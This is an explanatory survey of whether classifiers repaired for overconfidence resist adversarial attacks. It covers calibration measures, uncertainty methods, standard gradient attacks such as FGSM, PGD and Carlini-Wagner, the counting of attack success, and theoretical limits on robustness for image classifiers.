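# Do classifiers repaired for overconfidence resist standard adversarial attacks?

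## Overconfidence, its repair and adversarial attack

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a file "harmless" or "malware". Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which also give a probability, called the confidence, for the class they predict. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, or higher than the evidence for the prediction justifies. An uncertainty repair is any change to a classifier, during or after training, intended to remove overconfidence, and the result is called a repaired classifier.

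Neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network assign them to the wrong class, often with high confidence. Because these errors often come with overconfidence, several research groups have hoped that fixing overconfidence would also protect networks against attacks, or at least make the attacks detectable.

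### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number for each class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for an image, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The probabilities are therefore 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts "cat" with 84% confidence.

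If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the confidence jumps to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trace many high-confidence predictions to this fast growth of the exponential function in softmax. The calculation doesn't compare the input with the training data, so even a photograph of a lorry receives probabilities for cat, dog and fox that add up to one.

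### Poor calibration on ordinary inputs

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: for every value p, a share p of the predictions with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 are right. No finite test set can check this for every value, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

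ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. A hypothetical test with 100 predictions shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
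| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.09. The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence could produce the same figure.

On most of their image and text datasets, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 16.53%. They link these errors to large networks and weak regularisation (the training penalties that restrain a network's weights). Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Small models can be overconfident too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers,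 is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

Not all newer networks are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found their confidence too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older, less accurate model had an ECE of 0.038. Whether a classifier is overconfident therefore depends on the network and the kind of input.

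### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind the training data did not contain, such as the lorry above. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. ECE cannot measure this overconfidence because noise has no correct digit, so accuracy is undefined. Confidence still partly separated digits from noise. In a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 90% figure is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups.

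Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, say that without evidence for any class, a classifier's confidence in each class on such an input should equal the class's base rate, which is one third each for cat, dog and fox if the three are equally common. They measure the average distance from that ideal and call it the out-of-distribution calibration error.

In experiments by Dey and colleagues, reducing one kind of overconfidence did little to reduce another. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then adjusted its probabilities with sigmoid regression, a standard calibration method. The ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but the out-of-distribution error on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, stayed at 0.20. They also trained a network for CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, on noise. Its error on noise fell from 0.28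 to 0.01, while its error on house numbers rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, who invented this noise training, report a better result with a different network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018): average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. Dey and colleagues attribute such differences to the network architecture and the choice of datasets.

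### The families of repair

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class stays the same. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held back from training. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

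The method assumes that future inputs resemble the held-back examples, and researchers have long tested calibration methods mainly under that assumption, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). When the inputs differ, the method can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised one recent model's ECE by 0.034 on heavily corrupted photographs.

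Classifiers can be trained directly on noise or outliers to make them less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the classifier for giving any class more than an equal share of the probability. A stricter version, ACET, searches near each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident and applies the penalty there. Outlier exposure, a related method, uses large collections of real but irrelevant images instead of noise.

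Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution and average the predictions over many draws of the weights. Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Both methods make it possible to see disagreement between individual predictions, which the average alone can hide. If one network gives "cat" 99% and another gives "dog" 99%, the average is an even split, the same as if both had given each class 50%. The conflicting 99% predictions point to epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the training data did not settle the answer, while the matching 50% predictions indicate an ambiguous image. Mutual information distinguishes these cases. It is the entropy (the spread) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0.92 bits for the disagreeing pair and zero for the agreeing pair.

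Dirichlet classifiers, or evidential classifiers, try to draw a similar distinction with a single network. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. The outputs (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third, but the small total means there is little evidence, while the large total means there is strong evidence of a tie.

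Distance-based kernels make a classifier's output depend on functions that shrink with distance from the training data. Far from every training example, all logits approach zero, so the softmax gives every class the same probability. Dey and colleagues fit such functions to an already trained network so that its probabilities return to the base rates far from the data.

### What an attacker may do

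Unlike the noise images above, an adversarial example is close to a real input, and a person would still give it the original class. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, distinguish it from "fooling images", meaningless patterns that lie far from all training data but that a network still classifies with confidence.

Any test of protection must specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form. The goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen class (a targeted attack). A perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the attacker's capability, which requires the altered input x′ to satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance from the original x. The limit rests on the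 assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class unchanged. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct class.

D is usually a norm. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest single change, so a budget of 0.03 lets the attacker move every value by up to 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and moving every value by 0.03 gives a distance of 1.66. An ℓ2 budget of 1.66 would also let the attacker switch two values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Success rates under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but they argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic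 conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, which may be confidence scores or only labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places a range of "gray-box" attackers in between. Researchers test mainly against white-box attackers, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. A white-box attacker of a repaired classifier therefore knows the repair, the uncertainty score and any threshold. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

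### Three meanings of "helps"

Suppose an attacker alters a cat photograph to make a classifier label it "dog". A repaired classifier might still label it "cat", or it might label it "dog" with 40% confidence instead of 99%. The system might also abstain, which means giving no answer when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier's labels withstand attack. It is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, regardless of confidence. The appropriate test is a label attack, which tries only to change the class.

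Researchers compare a classifier's confidence on attacked inputs with its confidence on ordinary ones, but averages can be misleading. Hein and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Average confidence on the adversarial examples was 1.00 for the ordinary network and 0.63 for the network trained with ACET. However, the ACET network's confidence distinguished adversarial from ordinary images barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. A threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 59% of the adversarial ones.

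Evaluating abstention, also called selective prediction, requires counting both the wrong answers that get through and the ordinary inputs that the system refuses, because a system that refuses everything makes no errors but is useless. If an attack changes the predicted labels of 900 out of 1,000 images and the system then refuses 800 of those 900, robust accuracy is 10%, but only 100 wrong answers reach the user. Whether that is a success depends on how many ordinary images the system refuses at the same refusal threshold. Since any single threshold is arbitrary, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) measure accuracy over a range of thresholds in *Attacking Bayes*. A wrong label is of little use to the attacker unless its uncertainty is low, so a full test also needs a confidence attack, which raises or lowers the reported confidence itself.

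NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that abstained on uncertain inputs and sent them to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs, made by simple means such as cropping and blurring. This count does not show how many other adversarial examples passed with high confidence. NIST also warns that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, but Feng and colleagues point out that the proof relies on an inefficient computation to convert a detector into a classifier.

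### The hope that attacks look uncertain

Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, since most arrangements of pixels look like noise. Researchers call this part the data manifold. Smith and Gal examined the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where training has not constrained the network's output. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adds that attacks would end up there because the boundaries between classes extend beyond the manifold, and an image deep inside its own class may be much closer to a boundary out there than to one on the manifold. If so, a classifier with low confidence wherever it lacks data would expose the attack, even if the label changed.

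Early experiments were encouraging. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported higher uncertainty on adversarial digits than on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) found the same with several kinds of Bayesian network and proposed using these networks to detect adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues object that the second study used only a weak one-step attack on MNIST.

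There were reasons from the start to doubt that repaired classifiers would resist attack. The work on Prior Networks acknowledges that some adversarial examples are natural-looking images on the manifold. Smith and Gal noted that an attack that pushes the probability of one class towards 100% lowers the entropy of the prediction, which mutual information can never exceed. A successful attack on the label can therefore suppress the uncertainty signal that should reveal it. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) then presented inputs that looked like the originals but that Bayesian networks misclassified without unusual uncertainty. It remains an open question whether an attacker with a small budget can still change the label after a repair has lowered confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and can do so without raising the uncertainty.

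## The standard attacks and how their success is counted

Researchers have mostly tested repaired classifiers with attacks that others had developed for ordinary networks. Nearly all of these attacks rely on gradients, as training does. During training, a loss function scores each prediction, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change with each weight. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the correct class less probable. The aim is to find the change δ that does the most damage within the budget:

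maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, x the original image and y its correct class. Computing the exact maximum is impractical for most modern networks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that the problem is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear parts, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The standard attacks therefore approximate the maximum, some better than others.

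### One step: FGSM

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

For example, a classifier with two inputs computes one logit, z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, and predicts "cat" if z is positive. For a cat with the input (0.5, 0.4), the logit is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 57%. The gradient of the loss is (−0.85, 1.28), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the first input and adds 0.1 to the second, which gives (0.4, 0.5). The new logit is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the probability of "cat" falls to 45% and the predicted label changes.

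The logit fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3). For a linear classifier like this one, no other change within the budget lowers the logit more. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the logit moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the logit moves by almost 1, although no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

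In a deep network, the gradient approximates the loss well only near the starting point, so an attack that takes one large step can miss misclassified inputs within the perturbation budget.

### Many steps: PGD and BIM

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. If a pixel has the value 250 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and the budget is 8, the permitted range is 242 to 255. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several such points.

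The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), is a close variant that starts from the original image. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

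They also measured how much the strength of the attack matters. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for PGD with seven steps and 45.8% for PGD with twenty steps. A similarly trained MNIST network was 93.2% accurate under PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% accurate with 100 steps from twenty starting points.

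The gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD can be far larger. De Palma and colleagues describe a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step adversarial examples still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%.

### The smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that produces an error. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as linear around the current image. For a linear classifier with weights w and logit z, the shortest route to the boundary between two classes is

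r = −(z / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the two-input example, this gives a change of (−0.046, +0.069), which has length 0.083, compared with 0.141 for the FGSM step. With more than two classes, DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary. Since real networks are not linear, it repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes. It also lengthens the final change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

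DeepFool stops when a wrong class scores barely higher than the right one. A system that abstains when the top scores are close would probably refuse many of these images, but an attacker could perturb them further to widen the gap.

The Carlini-Wagner attack allows for this. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, choose a target class t and solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

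Z stands for the logits. If the logits of "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 1 and the target is "dog", f starts at 2 and reaches zero when "dog" ties with "cat". κ sets how far the target must lead before f stops falling. With three classes, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 98.7%, so an attacker can produce confident errors by setting κ high. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks, also gives an untargeted form, in which any wrong class may overtake the correct one.

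The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and Carlini and Wagner find it by 20 rounds of binary search. They also write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w, so every candidate is a valid image.

They work with logits because gradients computed from probabilities can be too small to guide an attack. In their experiments, the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth near the original images but one half at the closest adversarial examples. Tiny gradients can make a vulnerable network look robust, which is called gradient masking.

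On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Some later studies use the name "Carlini-Wagner" for a different procedure. Mądry and colleagues put the Carlini-Wagner loss into PGD with a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under this attack, close to its accuracy under ordinary PGD.

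### AutoAttack and transfer attacks

A tester can accidentally weaken PGD, for example by choosing a bad step size. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every network and dataset.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio. This ratio is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, where the first belongs to the correct class, it is −2/3. A temperature of 2 halves all three logits but leaves the ratio unchanged, so temperature scaling cannot affect this attack. The third attack, FAB, looks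 for a minimal change, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if the classifier's output shows that it helped.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Two attacks that each fool half of the images may fool different halves, which would leave no image robust. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure.

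In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and feeds them to another. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these attacks work because networks learn similar weights when trained on the same task. They averaged the predictions of twelve networks on MNIST, and this ensemble had an error rate of 87.9% on examples made against one of the twelve, compared with 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble.

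Transferred adversarial examples are often much less effective than a direct attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate under direct seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its normal accuracy, on those made on a copy trained only on ordinary images. If transferred examples do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack is probably faulty or the network's gradients are masked.

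In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, Grezes (2023) reported that a Bayesian network on MNIST allowed no successful attacks at small perturbation budgets, but he had made the adversarial images with FGSM on an ordinary network. The result therefore doesn't show whether the Bayesian network would resist a direct attack.

### Classifiers that predict at random

A Bayesian network averages its predictions over random draws of its weights, so the attacker has to lower the average probability of the correct class. Suppose a classifier averages three draws, each a linear function of two inputs that gives the correct class a logit of 0.2. The first draw has weights (3, −1) and the other two have weights (1, 2).

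An FGSM step against the first draw alone, with ε = 0.1, changes the input by (−0.1, +0.1). That draw's logit falls to −0.2, but the other two rise to 0.3, and the average probability of the correct class is still 53%. A step against the average prediction lowers both coordinates of the input by 0.1. The logits become 0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average probability drops to 48% and the predicted label flips. A tester who attacked only the first draw would have recorded this input as robust.

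Feng and colleagues give the appropriate step, which belongs to a technique called expectation over transformation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(E[p(x)], y))

E[p(x)] is the average prediction. Averaging the gradients of the separate losses, instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the average prediction, gives a weaker attack. With two classes, if a draw gives the correct class probability p, the weaker attack weights that draw's logit gradient by 1 − p, while the correct one weights it in proportion to p(1 − p). For a draw that the attack has already fooled, with p = 0.01, these weights are 0.99 and about 0.01. For a draw still at p = 0.6, they are 0.40 and 0.24. The weaker attack therefore concentrates on draws it has already fooled, where there is little left to gain.

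Feng and colleagues found both mistakes in published tests. Zhang and colleagues (2021) had attacked one random draw, while Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues' own tests used 10 draws at each attack step and 100 for the final prediction.

### From robust accuracy to success rate

Robust accuracy is a share of all test inputs. The attack success rate covers only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack:

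success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

The formula assumes that an input misclassified without an attack also counts as an error under attack. A classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 4% robust accuracy has a success rate of 90/94, or about 96%. Feng and colleagues measured nearly these accuracies for one Bayesian network under PGD on CIFAR-10.

The success rate differs from the plain error rate under attack, especially when the classifier makes many ordinary errors. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of images under twenty-step PGD, but it misclassified 12.7% even without an attack, so the attack succeeded on 48% of the images the network had classified correctly.

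Attacks without a fixed budget are better measured by distance, the size of the change needed to fool the classifier, than by success rate. Carlini and Wagner report success on 100% of images, but they count a success however large the change. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger change than the budget allows. The average distance can also mislead, because an untargeted attack needs no change for images the classifier already gets wrong. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the other 20% of images have a distance of zero, which lowers the average.

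A wrong label with low confidence may do no harm, so a count of successful attacks on repaired classifiers may need to consider confidence. Grezes counts an attack as successful only if the wrong class receives more than 50% confidence. In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack changes 900 of those labels. The attack has 900 successes if every wrong label counts, 500 if the confidence must exceed 0.5, and 150 if it must exceed 0.8, the level below which the system abstains.

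| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate among the 940 |
|---|---|---|
| The label becomes wrong | 900 | 96% |
| The label becomes wrong with confidence above 0.5 | 500 | 53% |
| The label becomes wrong and the system does not abstain | 150 | 16% |

The same attack on the same classifier can therefore have a success rate of 96% or 16%. The 16% also depends on using all 940 images as the denominator. If the system would have abstained on 140 of them without an attack, and all 150 wrong answers came from the other 800, the success rate on those 800 is 19%.

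Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on MNIST to attack a small kernel classifier whose confidence falls with distance from its training data. Counted by label, it failed on 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on these errors was only 1.2%. At most 2.4% of the errors can therefore have had a confidence above 0.5, so by Grezes's rule it hardly failed at all. However, its average confidence on ordinary digits was only 60.6%, so a strict threshold might also have rejected many of those.

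A rule that counts only confident errors also leaves out attacks that stop a classifier from recognising its inputs. Under such a rule, FGSM never succeeded in Grezes's MNIST experiments against the network he had retrained longest, because the network gave all ten digits equal probability on every attacked image, even at the smallest budget. The network therefore failed to recognise digits that a person could still read. That failure is enough for an attacker who wants to disable such a system, for instance to flood its human reviewers with work.

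Feng and colleagues compute accuracy over a range of thresholds. They mix equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, have the system refuse between 0% and 99% of them, starting with the most uncertain, and average the accuracy on the images it accepts. If the classifier is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random refusal scores 50%, and a detector that refuses all the ordinary images first scores 12.5%.

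### What a test can settle

The table lists the attacks in several of the main studies. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Classifiers | Attacks | Data and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Kernel classifier, ensemble, ordinary networks | FGSM, transfer | MNIST (0.25) |
| Rawat and colleagues | Bayesian | FGSM | MNIST |
| Smith and Gal | Bayesian | FGSM, BIM | Photographs of cats and dogs |
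| Mądry and colleagues | Trained on adversarial examples | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss, transfer | MNIST (0.3), CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
| Carbone and colleagues; Bortolussi and colleagues | Bayesian | FGSM, PGD | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bayesian with an added training penalty | FGSM, PGD | MNIST, CIFAR-10 (mostly below the usual budgets) |
| Grezes | Networks with limited range, Bayesian | FGSM, transfer; PGD and Carlini-Wagner on speech | MNIST, spoken commands (many budgets) |
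| Feng and colleagues | Bayesian, ordinary | FGSM, PGD, PGD+ (which also lowers uncertainty) | MNIST (0.3), FashionMNIST (0.1), CIFAR-10 (8/255) |

The usual budget for MNIST is almost ten times that for CIFAR-10 because MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after large changes. Hein and colleagues allowed 0.1 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the usual 8/255, so their results are not comparable with results at the usual budget.

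A successful attack proves that an error exists within the budget, whatever method found it. Feng and colleagues, for example, did not run AutoAttack because PGD had already broken all their Bayesian networks. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. In Grezes's speech experiments, his networks mostly did better than an ordinary one against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but PGD fooled them as reliably as it fooled the ordinary one.

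Even the stronger attacks miss some errors. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) searched regions of the input space where a network is linear and found the smallest adversarial change in each. They showed that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can each grossly overestimate the robustness of some networks.

Some reported results are impossible. Mądry and colleagues point to a study by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), which reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

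For systems that abstain, a label attack can show that detection fails, but not that it works. If the wrong answers get past the threshold even though the attacker made no attempt to lower the uncertainty, detection has failed at that budget. If the system refuses them, detection may still fail against an attacker who knows the threshold and also targets the uncertainty.

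## Theory: why correct uncertainty does not protect the label

Failed attacks prove little, so the claim that an uncertainty repair protects the label needs theoretical support. A few theorems about classifiers with good uncertainty rule out certain adversarial examples, but they apply only to inputs far from the training data or to idealised models that nobody can build exactly.

### Guarantees far from the data

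Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class has a single formula of this kind.

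Hein and colleagues prove that these networks become overconfident far from the data. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number s, then for almost every x there is a class k whose probability approaches certainty:

softmaxₖ(f(s·x)) → 1 as s → ∞

The points s·x form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as s increases, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

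Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.5s + 1 for "cat", 0.3s + 2 for "dog" and 0.1s for "fox". The confidence in "cat" is 73% at s = 10 and 99.99% at s = 50. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at s = 50 to 98.9%, but at s = 100 it reaches 99.99% again. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a refusal threshold can detect such inputs, and only a different architecture can solve the problem.

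One such architecture is the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose logits are sums of functions centred on the training inputs x₁ to x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, K the number of classes, and A the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Hein and colleagues show that every class probability is within τ of 1/K whenever

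r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kτ))

The reason is that no two logits can differ by more than A · exp(−γr²), which shrinks quickly with distance.

This bound doesn't restrict where the classifier puts the boundary between its training inputs. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier has one "cat" training input at 0 and one "dog" at 0.2, each with a weight of 10 for its own class, and γ is 100. At distances of more than 0.27 from both, the bound keeps each probability between 49% and 51%. But the classifier is 99.9% confident in "cat" at 0.05 and equally confident in "dog" at 0.15. If inputs up to 0.17 really show cats, changing an input from 0.05 to 0.15 produces a confident error, even though the bound still holds.

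For images, the difference in scale is large. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1. A uniform noise image the size of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 32, so multiplying it by 8.1 moves it by about 227. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem does not directly cover inputs with a limited range. Still, when Hein and colleagues clipped such inputs back to the valid range, the network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

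The kernel repair by Dey and colleagues replaces the linear formula in each region containing training data with a Gaussian function, and classifies each input using only the nearest Gaussian. A small constant added to every class's likelihood returns the predicted probabilities to the base rates far from the data. A small change to an input near the data can still make a different Gaussian the nearest one and so change the label.

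### Average accuracy and chosen inputs

Calibration has a similar gap even on familiar inputs, because it holds only on average over naturally occurring inputs, whereas an attacker chooses the input.

Consider two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, and 100 independent features. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for class +1 or −0.3 for class −1. Bayes' rule gives the exact log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities:

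log [P(+1 | x) / P(−1 | x)] = 0.6 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)

A classifier that uses this formula outputs the true probabilities, so it is perfectly calibrated and has no epistemic uncertainty. For inputs from class +1, the log-odds have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 6. The classifier is wrong only when the log-odds fall below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean, so its accuracy is 99.87%. With a single feature, its accuracy would be only 62%.

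An attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 against the true class. For class +1, this lowers the log-odds by 0.6 × 60 = 36, so their mean becomes −18 and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The shift has an ℓ2 length of 6, while two random members of the same class are typically about 14 apart.

The classifier's confidence does not reveal the attack. Shifted inputs from class +1 have exactly the same distribution as ordinary inputs from class −1, so the average confidence stays at 99.87%, but in the wrong class. If the attacker shifts both classes, the attacked inputs as a whole have the same distribution as the ordinary ones. Any score computed from the input, including its density, then distinguishes attacked from ordinary inputs no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

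An attacker with a budget of only 0.3 can move both classes to a mean of zero, where they are indistinguishable, so no classifier, calibrated or not, can exceed 50% robust accuracy. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives general limits of this kind from the geometry of the classes.

The example also assumes that a shifted input keeps its original class. If the true class depended only on the 100 features, most shifted inputs would belong to the other class, and the classifier's changed prediction would be correct. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) analyses the case where the true labels come from a Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class. In that case, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, and if that classifier is unique, standard training is enough to achieve both. For photographs, people supply the labels, and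 they may rely on different features than a network does.

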